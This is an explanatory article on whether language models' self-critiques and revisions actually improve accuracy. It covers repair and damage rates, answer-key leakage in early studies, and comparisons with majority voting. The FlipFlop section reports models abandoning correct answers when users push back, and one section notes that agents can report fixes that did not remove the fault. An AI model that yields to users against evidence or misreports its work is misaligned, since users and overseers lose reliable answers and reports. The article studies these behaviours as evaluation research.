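# Do language models' self-critiques and stated improvements predict real performance gains?

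## What is being claimed, and how a gain is counted

Self-correction is a technique in which a large language model (the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT or Claude) reviews an answer it has produced and writes a new one. A self-critique is the model's written assessment of what is wrong with its own output. Developers like self-correction because it needs no retraining, only another run of the same model with a different instruction. An agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps with the help of tools, may also propose changes to its own code, prompts or stored notes, with a prediction that they will improve its results. How much a self-critique or a prediction of this kind is worth depends on what exactly it claims and on how one counts an improvement.

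### The critique-and-revise loop

In an invented example, a model is asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The model answers 16:05. A second prompt contains the question and this answer and asks the model to find any mistakes. The model writes that 95 minutes is one hour and 35 minutes, so the arrival time should be ten minutes later. A third prompt adds the critique and asks for a corrected answer, and the model gives 16:15, which is right.

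The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls these stages initial response, feedback and refinement. An earlier survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), describes the last two as functions. A critic takes the question and the answer and returns feedback, which may be a number, a good-or-bad label or prose. A refiner takes the question, the answer and the feedback and returns a new answer. Some procedures leave out the critic. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, used all three stages for difficult reasoning questions, but for logic puzzles and word games they only showed the model its previous answer and asked for a revised one. A gain from the shorter procedure can't be credited to a critique, because the model didn't have to write one.

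The loop can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the first answer had been the correct 16:15. Given the same request for mistakes, the model might write that 95 minutes is one hour and 25 minutes, and change the answer to 16:05. Both critiques are fluent and specific, and a reader who can't do the sum can't tell which one is right.

The train example is a case of intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer with no tool result, correct answer, human or other model to guide it. If the model had looked up a timetable before revising, it would have had external feedback, which can also come from programs that run code, search engines, proof checkers and human readers. If an answer improves after a failed software test, the gain shows that the model can use a test result. That is useful, but it is not evidence that the model can find its own mistakes.

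In some experiments, the known correct answer, or oracle label, decides whether the model should revise. Kamoi and colleagues class these experiments as unrealistic because the correct answer isn't available in real use. They also object to comparisons in which only the revision step has a search engine. The model could have used the search engine for its first answer too, so part of the apparent gain comes from withholding it at that stage.

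### Diagnosis, verdict, forecast and report

A coding agent might end its session with this message: "The loop stopped one item early. I fixed it. The new version is better and will score higher on the benchmark." The message contains four claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

"The loop stopped one item early" is a diagnosis, and checking it requires knowing where the errors really are, for instance because people have marked the faulty step in each output. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits the skill into detecting that there is an error, locating it and correcting it. Its detection rates ran from 10% for Claude to 82% for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. But a detection rate alone proves little, because a model that calls every answer wrong will detect every error. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) therefore compares how often models revise wrong answers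 with how often they revise right ones. A model that can detect errors revises wrong answers more often, and the size of this gap depended on the task. Knowing that an answer is wrong also doesn't guarantee a better one. In a multiple-choice test in the same paper, revision with oracle guidance corrected as few as 17% of the wrong answers, while guessing again at random would have corrected a third.

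When a model says "the new version is better", its verdict can be tested by scoring both versions with the same rule, one the model does not control, and checking how often its preference matches the scores. The sample must include cases in which the old version was better; otherwise a model that always prefers its latest draft will look like a good judge. Often the verdict concerns a single answer, which the model labels correct or incorrect without changing it. No answer has been repaired or damaged at that stage, and Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the right measures are then false positives (wrong answers the model accepts) and false negatives (right answers it rejects).

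To test a forecast such as "this will score higher", evaluators need to record it before the run, then measure the score with and without the change on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in producing or selecting the change. One success is weak evidence that the agent can predict gains. With many forecasts, evaluators can measure how often the direction was right and whether the changes with the most confident forecasts gained the most.

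An agent that says "I fixed it" is reporting that it made an edit in the past and that the edit removed the fault. The session log shows whether the agent made the edit and ran the tests it mentions. Whether the fault is gone can only be checked by observing the program's behaviour, because an agent can honestly report an edit that did not remove the fault.

A model can diagnose an error correctly and then fail to fix it. A revision can also succeed after a critique that named the wrong error, because revising gives the model a second attempt at the problem. People still tend to accept the model's whole message once one part of it checks out, usually the diagnosis, because it is the most concrete part.

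### Repairs, damage and net gain

Researchers usually summarize a revision experiment by its net gain, which is accuracy after revision minus accuracy before it. This number combines two opposite changes, wrong answers that become right and right answers that become wrong.

Write a for the initial accuracy. The repair rate r is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate d is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − a of all questions, so repairs add (1 − a)r to the accuracy. Right answers make up a share a, so damage takes away ad. Hence

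net gain = (1 − a)r − ad

Revision has no net effect when r/d = a/(1 − a), helps when r/d is larger, and hurts when it is smaller.

In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions and gets 120 right, so a = 0.6. Revision repairs 20 of the 80 wrong answers (r = 0.25) and damages 12 of the 120 right ones (d = 0.10). The model ends with 128 right answers, a gain of 4 percentage points, though a gain of that size on 200 questions may be chance. The ratio r/d is 2.5, above the break-even ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

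If r and d stay the same but the model starts with 180 right answers (a = 0.9), revision repairs 5 of the 20 wrong answers and damages 18 of the 180 right ones. That leaves 167 right answers, a loss of 6.5 points. Accuracy falls because the model now has more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair. At these rates, revision raises accuracy if initial accuracy is below r/(r + d), about 71%, and lowers it if initial accuracy is above that.

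The requirement rises steeply as initial accuracy approaches 100%. Reitich calculates that the repair rate must be 3 times the damage rate at an initial accuracy of 75%, and 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above 1/19 (about 5%) would lower accuracy even if revision repaired every wrong answer.

Real results show the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, who calls the two rates recovery and harm, measured them across 29 openly available models. Two of his cases happen to have the same repair rate, 35.0%:

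| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Repaired | Damaged | Damage rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The smaller model changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still had a large net gain because it started with so few right answers. A large gain is therefore poor evidence of good self-critique unless we also know the model's starting accuracy.

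The formula is exact for the questions on which somebody measured r and d. Carrying the rates over to other questions is a guess, and my invented jump from 60% to 90% would be a risky one in practice, since a model that gets more questions right probably has harder ones left among its errors.<br>

Reitich tested this with arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. When the mix of levels changed, predictions using one pair of rates pooled across all levels missed the true accuracy by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 points when each level had its own rates.

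Calculating r and d requires each question's result before and after revision, scored by the same rule, not just the totals. Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Reitich shows that these totals fit anything from no repairs and 8 damaged answers to 9 repairs and 17 damaged answers, so the repair rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In a second experiment, oracle labels prevented the model from changing its right answers, and the total rose to 195. Because no right answers could be damaged, the gain must consist of exactly four repairs.

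Papers also differ in their denominators. Stav and colleagues give repairs and damage as shares of all questions, which makes damage look mild when few answers were right at first. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired its answers to 11% of all questions and damaged 8.5%, a net gain of 2.5 points. But only 11% of its answers had been right at first, so its damage rate, the share of those right answers it made wrong, was 77%.

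The scoring program can also count a repair when the model corrected nothing, because it has to find the answer in free text. If the first response runs out of space before it states an answer, the program marks it wrong. If the revision then states the answer that the first response was heading for, the program counts a repair. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated such cases from those in which both answers were readable. In the 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in content did. Anyone who counts repairs should count unreadable answers separately.

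Long answers are often partly right, and the same arithmetic applies to their parts. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) lists the facts that a complete answer to a finance question must state and counts how many of them revision recovers or loses. With the rates from the invented example, revision recovers more facts than it loses, on average, once a draft misses more than about 29% of the required facts, so a single error in an otherwise complete answer doesn't justify revising it.

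### Confidence and critique

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the two rates as measures of two abilities. Confidence is the ability to keep a right answer, measured by the confidence level, 1 − d. Critique is the ability to turn a wrong answer into a right one, measured by the critique score, r. Accuracy after revision is then the weighted sum a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r, and subtracting a gives the net-gain formula again.

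The names "confidence level" and "critique score" slightly overstate what the metrics measure. A high confidence level may only mean that the model rarely changes its answers. DeepSeek-7B-Chat kept 95.9% of its right answers on GSM8K but corrected only 5.6% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy barely changed. The critique score doesn't require a written critique, because the revision prompt in the main experiments only repeated the question.

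Yang and colleagues then tried to shift Llama3-8B-Instruct's behavior in each direction, using one prompt that stressed confidence in right answers and another that told the model to look for errors. The table gives the rates for each prompt. The net gains for the two new prompts follow from the formula and the initial accuracies, which were 71.0% on GSM8K and 62.3% on BoolQ.

| Revision prompt | GSM8K: repair / damage | Net gain | BoolQ: repair / damage | Net gain |
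|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 44.9% / 8.3% | +7.1 | 29.8% / 14.0% | +2.5 |
| Confidence | 32.9% / 6.5% | +4.9 | 8.9% / 3.9% | +0.9 |
| Critique | 47.9% / 22.3% | −1.9 | 62.3% / 45.4% | −4.8 |

They found that the prompt that raised one ability lowered the other. Telling the model to find errors produced more repairs, but also so much extra damage that the gain turned into a loss. Zhang saw something similar with 11 models and five prompts on BoolQ, where more forceful instructions to switch answers added more damage than repairs.

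Better evidence can improve the balance between the errors a model repairs and the correct text it damages. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compares models that correct speech transcripts with and without the recording. One model changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" when it lacked the audio, but left the phrase alone when it had the audio. When models corrected their own transcripts, access to the recording reduced both repairs and damage on all three sets of recordings, but it reduced damage more.

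Training can also shift the balance. Yang and colleagues trained one model only on examples in which a wrong answer becomes right. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its repair rate reached 98.9%, but its damage rate reached 98.7%, because it had learned to reverse nearly every answer. Training on a mixture that also included right answers to keep made the model better than an ordinarily trained one at both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones.

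The two rates also limit what repeated self-correction can achieve. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if r and d stay constant from round to round, accuracy approaches r/(r + d) wherever it starts. In the invented example, that is the 71% turning point. Over two rounds, a model that starts at 60% rises to 64% and then to about 67%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 83.5% and then to about 79%. In the paper's experiments, accuracy closely followed the predicted curves over five rounds. The procedure showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again.

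## Testing whether a model can correct itself without outside help

The basic test of intrinsic self-correction compares a model's first and final answers to a set of questions with known answers. Evaluators use the known answers only for scoring, not to decide which answers the model revises or when it stops.

The first answers also have to be a fair starting point. Kamoi and colleagues require "best-possible initial responses," which the model writes with all the instructions and information it will have when it revises. If only the revision prompt mentions a limit of 100 words, the second version will be shorter because the model followed a new instruction, not because it corrected a mistake. Several early reports of large gains broke one of these two rules.

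### The original claim

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) repeated the critique-and-revise loop up to four times for each draft. The prompts contained examples of good feedback, which had to identify the faulty passage and propose a concrete change. In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. It then criticized the program as slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, which it used in the next version.

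They tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the three:

| Task | Measure | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Preferred by a GPT-4 judge | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preferred by a GPT-4 judge | 3.8% | 36.2% |
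| Inventing acronyms | Preferred by a GPT-4 judge | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Using 20–30 given words in a text | Words covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code faster | Programs optimized | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The first three rows show how often the judge chose each version in a direct comparison, with ties making up the rest, not accuracy before and after revision. The 49-point difference for dialogue is therefore a gap in preference, and the 20-point average mixes such gaps with ordinary gains. The judge was also a version of the model under test. Human judges preferred the revised dialogue replies too, by 48% to 20% with 33% ties. They were members of the research team but didn't know which version was which. This is good evidence that people liked the revised replies better, but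 a model can make a reply more engaging without finding an error in it.

Mathematics was the only task in which each question had a single right answer, and all three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points on it. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the solutions, although only about 75% were right, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When Madaan and colleagues used the correct answers to send only wrong solutions back for revision, GPT-3.5, which had gained nothing without this help, rose from 64.1% to 68.9%.

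### How the answer key leaks into the result

Other early methods, including RCI and Reflexion, had reported much larger gains in reasoning. RCI asks a model to criticise and improve its answer, while in Reflexion an agent writes notes on its failures before trying again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reproduced gains of this kind and then ran the loop again without the oracle labels (the known correct answers). They tested models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

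| Model and benchmark | First answers | With oracle labels | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
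| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain in the third column disappears when the labels are removed, because the labels determine which answers the model revises. With labels, a program compares the model's answer with the key. If they match, the program accepts the answer, so the model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one. If they don't match, the program prompts the model to look for problems in an answer that is certain to have one. The model revises its answer and the program checks again, stopping at the first match or after two rounds.

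When labels are used to request revisions only after wrong answers, the damage rate is zero, however bad the critiques are. The request also reveals that the previous answer was wrong, which is a large hint on a multiple-choice question. CommonSenseQA offers five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it had then guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried, it would have corrected a quarter of these answers in the first round and half by the end of the second, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. The score with labels was 89.7%, so random guessing could have produced most of the gain.

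Without labels, GPT-3.5 lost about half of its accuracy on the same questions after one round. This was partly because the prompt told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implied that there were some. In one example, the model was asked what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword would result in, and it correctly chose "puncture wound". During the review, it wrote that fencers normally use blunted swords and switched to "competition", although the question specified a sharp sword.

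Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral prompts, one of which told the model to assume that its answer could be either correct or incorrect. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, still didn't improve on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA, but with the best of these prompts its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point on each. Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 64.0% on CommonSenseQA to 43.0% or lower after revision. For the strongest models of 2023, then, self-correction is better described as unhelpful than as seriously harmful, and the amount of harm depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

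They also found a problem with one of Self-Refine's successes, a task that required using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them, while the feedback prompt told it to identify missing words. When they reran the original prompts with GPT-3.5, the revision procedure, which used seven calls to the model, raised coverage of the given words from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all the words. This raised the first drafts' coverage to 81.8%, and the original revision procedure then lowered it to 75.1%.

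Kamoi and colleagues point to the same weakness in studies of harmful text, where researchers asked the model to remove harmful content from a response but had not initially asked it to avoid such content. This kind of loop can still help someone who writes incomplete prompts. But the developer who wrote the feedback prompt supplied the knowledge of what a good answer requires, and the model could have used it from the start.

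### Asking "Are you sure?"

A review prompt can change a model's answer even when it doesn't ask the model to reason through the problem again. In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks, such as recognizing logical fallacies and answering legal or scientific questions. After each answer, a simulated user sent one of five short challenges, and the model either confirmed or changed its answer. To avoid counting random changes, they excluded tasks on which a model had barely beaten guessing.

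| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| A user with a linguistics PhD disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

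The paper's main figures, 46% of answers changed and an average loss of 17 points, combine all five challenges. The last three assert that the answer is wrong, so a model that changes its answer may be showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user seems to believe. Only the first two challenges come close to testing intrinsic self-correction, and the losses on those are about half the average or less.

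In every row, the models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to offset the number of right answers they could spoil. The clearest example is GPT-4, which changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones across the five challenges, yet lost 6.4 points. Its average accuracy started at 88.4%, so to improve, it had to correct wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. It did so at most three times as often, since some of the wrong answers it changed will have stayed wrong.

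### When checking is easier than answering

Self-correction rests on the idea that it's easier to recognize an error than to avoid making it. Kamoi and colleagues concluded from research up to May 2024 that this holds only for certain tasks. They found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks with feedback it had produced from a prompt alone. Models could usually revise well when the feedback was reliable, so the weak point was the feedback. Madaan and colleagues had seen signs of this when they read 35 failed revisions of mathematics and code. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and misidentified where the error was in 33%. The model received good feedback but carried it out badly in only 6%.

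According to the survey, self-correction works in three cases. The first is when the model gets reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program. The second is when it has been trained on a large number of corrections, which is discussed later with trained models. The third is intrinsic self-correction on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

When a model is asked to name some politicians born in New York, it has to come up with several people who fit. It can then check its answer by asking itself separately where each person was born, and a wrong name can be removed without changing the others. A method called Chain-of-Verification works this way. Most tasks are harder to divide into parts like this. An error in a mathematical argument, for example, may only show when one follows the whole argument, which is nearly as hard as solving the problem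 again.

Kamoi and colleagues also say that researchers who claim a model can't correct itself should use strong review prompts and disclose if they withheld tools that a real user would have. By this standard, the 2023 experiments are stronger evidence of how models performed with simple instructions than of how they could perform with better ones.

### More methods and newer models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on one benchmark, CorrectBench, which has about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table shows average results across several models for the methods that use no outside tools. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MATH contains competition math problems. In the last row, the models were only told to reason step by step and didn't revise their answers.

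| Method | GPQA | MATH | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 18.6% | 75.1% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Self-Refine | +22.1 | +6.7 | +5.3 | +1.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +18.9 | +4.2 | +5.8 | −1.4 |
| RCI | +1.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Reflexion without tools | +0.7 | −10.1 | −18.8 | −16.1 |
| Step-by-step instruction only | −2.0 | −2.5 | +5.5 | −1.9 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction improves accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. The table supports this for two of the four methods. On GSM8K, the step-by-step instruction alone raised accuracy as much as the best revision methods did, which suggests that the first prompt was again too weak. On MATH, the same instruction didn't help, so a weak first prompt doesn't explain Self-Refine's 6.7-point gain, which may be a real effect of revision.

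The largest gains, on GPQA, are the hardest to interpret. GPQA usually has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%, but the models started at 18.6%. A score below chance often means that the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers, so some repairs may only have made an answer readable. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper's text reports a gain of 23.2 points for Chain-of-Verification, while its table reports 18.9.

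In June 2026, Stav and colleagues tested five models to find out which kinds of task intrinsic self-correction helps with. The tasks were difficult reasoning questions, word games and Boolean satisfiability problems, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that all the conditions in a list, called clauses, hold. The researchers split the questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of reasoning tasks, into those with and without answer options, and also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

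| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, free answer | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 17.0 → 25.7% | 27.8 → 26.5% | 9.5 → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 28.8 → 31.9% | 35.0 → 34.5% | 11.0 → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 35.3 → 47.0% | 39.0 → 42.8% | 13.5 → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 38.2 → 43.4% | 42.0 → 47.8% | 16.5 → 23.5% |
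| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100% | 80.9 → 82.3% | 84.0 → 85.1% | 34.2 → 35.4% |

The last row combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it for Humanity's Last Exam and two of the word games.

All five models improved on satisfiability and on the free-answer questions. The multiple-choice results were mixed. On BBEH, two models got slightly worse and three improved. On Humanity's Last Exam, all five scores went up, but only the gains of DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant, and even these could have happened without the models finding any errors. Random guessing on a question with five options is right 20% of the time, so a model that starts at 13.5% can reach 20% by guessing again.

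The contrast is sharper in the repair and damage rates, which follow from the paper's shares of all questions:

| Model | Satisfiability: repair / damage | BBEH multiple choice: repair / damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 12% / 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 20% / 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 0.5% | 11% / 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 0.7% | 27% / 23% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 25% / 3% |

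Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of its right answers on one task but changed more than a third of them to wrong ones on the other. The share of right answers a model loses this way varies by task, depending on whether the model has a good way to check that an answer is right.

### Why easy checking helps

A small invented satisfiability problem has three variables, A, B and C, and three clauses:

1. A is true or B is false.
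2. B is true or C is true.
3. A is false or C is false.

Suppose the model proposes that A and C are true and B is false. The first two clauses hold, but the third fails. This check shows that the answer is wrong and that either A or C has to change. If the model makes C false, the second clause fails unless it also makes B true. With both changes, all three clauses hold, and the model has a conclusive reason to stop.

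A satisfiability problem with 20 variables has more than a million possible assignments, so finding a solution can be very hard, but checking a proposed one takes only a single pass through the clauses. A model that carries out this pass correctly produces the equivalent of an oracle label. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the answer key kept the model from changing correct answers and identified the wrong ones that needed revision. In a satisfiability problem, the model can do both without the key because the question contains everything it needs for the check. It has no such check for a question about everyday knowledge, because it reviews its answer using the same beliefs that produced it.

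Part of the gain on satisfiability may still come from differences between the prompts. Stav and colleagues say they made sure the revision prompt contained no new information about the task. But it told the model to act as a strict verifier and go through the clauses one by one, while the first prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied them all. As with the word-coverage task, a fairer comparison would ask for the same check in the first answer. If the first answers then improved by the same amount, the check would still explain the gain, but a separate round of revision would be unnecessary.

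The pattern was also tested beyond satisfiability, on 23 types of task within BBEH. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easily answers to each type could be verified and how much reasoning the tasks required. The average gain from revision tended to be larger for tasks with answers that were easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated). It also tended to be larger for tasks that required more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54. Revision raised accuracy most, by 16.2 points, on logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. At the other end of the range, it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on recommending movies and by 3.4 points on recognizing sarcasm.

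The correlation is suggestive, but some tasks don't fit it. The house puzzles scored only 36 out of 100 for verifiability, though anyone can check a finished solution against the clues. Questions about completing sequences of brackets got the highest score, 83, but gained just 3.1 points. The two raters agreed closely, but both could have misjudged the same tasks. The correlation with verifiability was weak and not statistically significant for Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro taken alone.

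### Strong and weak starting points

Gemini Pro gained least on most of these tests. On satisfiability, it got only 3% of answers wrong at first and corrected them all. On the free-answer BBEH questions, it got 19% wrong at first but corrected only about 9% of these errors, while DeepSeek corrected 22% of its own. A model that already checks its work while reasoning faces harder remaining errors and may have little to add in a second pass. Tie and colleagues offer a similar explanation for DeepSeek-V3, whose accuracy on most of their tasks hardly changed.

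Self-correction can also fail when a model is very weak at the task to begin with, because revision can't help a model that lacks the skill to notice a bad answer or produce a better one. In Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from hints about its letters, Mistral Large scored close to zero and changed none of its guesses when it reviewed them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner to certain words and away from others. It replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The model had no single correct answer to check a clue against, and it replaced its first clue by default. But frequent revision doesn't always lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues in the same game, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

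The study by Stav and colleagues therefore gives better evidence for intrinsic self-correction than the early work did, particularly where a model can check its answer against conditions stated in the question. However, they compared the revised answers only with the model's first answers, not with a majority vote over several independent attempts. Revision requires at least one more call to the model, and some of the gains might have appeared if the model had used that call to answer the question again from scratch.

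## Comparing self-critique with new attempts at equal cost

A self-critique loop with three rounds calls the model seven times, once for the first answer and twice per round for a critique and a revision. If the last answer is right more often than the first, the critiques may have helped, or the model may have benefited from writing several times as much text, which can raise accuracy even if none of it is criticism. Comparing the loop with a single attempt can't distinguish between these explanations.

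Evaluators can separate the effect of critique from the effect of generating more text by using an equal-cost baseline, in which the model uses the same number of generated tokens (words and word fragments) on independent new attempts. In the invented example with 200 questions, the model got 120 right at first and 128 after critique and revision, a gain of 4 percentage points. Suppose new attempts using the same number of tokens get 134 right. Critique still improves on the first answers, but it scores 3 points below the baseline, so a user would do better to ask the question again.

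### Majority vote and its cost curve

The usual baseline is a majority vote, also known as self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times without seeing its earlier answers, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program then picks the most common final answer, so the model never has to judge which answer is right.

Voting works when right answers agree and wrong ones don't. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example with 20 stored responses, eight of which (40%) share the right answer. A program draws nine of the 20 at random and takes a vote. If the 12 wrong responses all differ, the vote is right 97.8% of the time. If they all agree, the vote is right 20.5% of the time.

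A vote therefore strengthens whatever answer the model favors. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested voting on GSM8K. When most attempts at a question were right, voting chose the right answer for 99.7% of questions. When right attempts were in the minority, it did so for only 19.3%, slightly less than the 21.7% from picking an attempt at random.

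Accuracy depends on the number of votes, so the baseline is a curve. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, builds the whole curve from one pool of attempts:

1. The model answers each question 16 times, and a program records each answer and its length in tokens.
2. For a given number of votes, say four, the program draws four of the 16 attempts at random, takes the vote and adds up their tokens. It repeats this 200 times and averages the results.
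3. Doing the same for other numbers of votes, from one to 16, gives a curve of accuracy against cost.
4. The program then measures how many tokens the critique method generated per question, including critiques that the user never sees, and reads the curve at that cost.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, got 70.1% on GSM8K with one attempt (297 tokens per question) and 80.9% with a vote over 16 attempts (4,749 tokens). Self-Refine got 72.0% using 1,784 tokens, about as many as six attempts. The voting curve is at 78.3% for that number of tokens, 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine.

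Gui and colleagues show how to calculate such averages exactly, without random draws. Their method needs a record of how many attempts gave each answer. A log that only marks attempts as right or wrong isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the wrong attempts gave the same answer.

A method can look better than it is when the baseline uses far more tokens. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a procedure that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the procedure scored 90.0%, while a vote over 20 attempts scored 90.6% with about five times as many tokens. But a vote over four attempts would also use about a fifth of the tokens of the 20-attempt vote, and the first few votes tend to bring most of the gain. Testing whether refinement saved tokens therefore requires a comparison with the four-attempt vote.

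A procedure that decides when to do extra work should also be compared with a baseline that can do the same. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models and calculated the effect of using the answer key to choose which questions went to a vote. This selective voting beat voting on every question in all 12 cases, with 23–30% of the computation. Users don't have the answer key, but a practical rule based on the first attempt still removed 36–79% of the computation.

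### Seven methods compared with the vote

Wang and colleagues had argued in 2024 that voting often beats more elaborate methods at comparable cost, but they used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no margins of error. In July 2026, Mirzaei repeated the comparison with 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a subset of the MATH competition problems. The models were Qwen2.5 versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B). As in the stricter experiments by Huang and colleagues, no method had access to the correct answers. The methods were:

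- Chain of thought, a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning.
- Plan-and-Solve, a single attempt that begins with a plan.
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique and revision.
- Reflexion, in which the model judges its answer and, if it thinks the answer is wrong, writes a reflection and tries again, up to three times.
- Forced Reflexion, Mirzaei's own variant, which always makes three retries.
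- Best-of-N, in which the model makes eight attempts and then picks one.
- Debate, in which three copies of the model read each other's answers, revise their own and finally vote.

All seven methods ran on the two smaller models and four of them also ran on the largest, for a total of 36 comparisons with voting. No method was significantly better than voting at equal cost. Ten results were significantly worse, all from the three methods in which the model always inspects its own output. The table gives their distance from voting in percentage points.

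| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 |

The asterisks mark differences that stayed significant after a correction for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark. With a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons at once, the only differences that remain significant are those for Best-of-N with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500.

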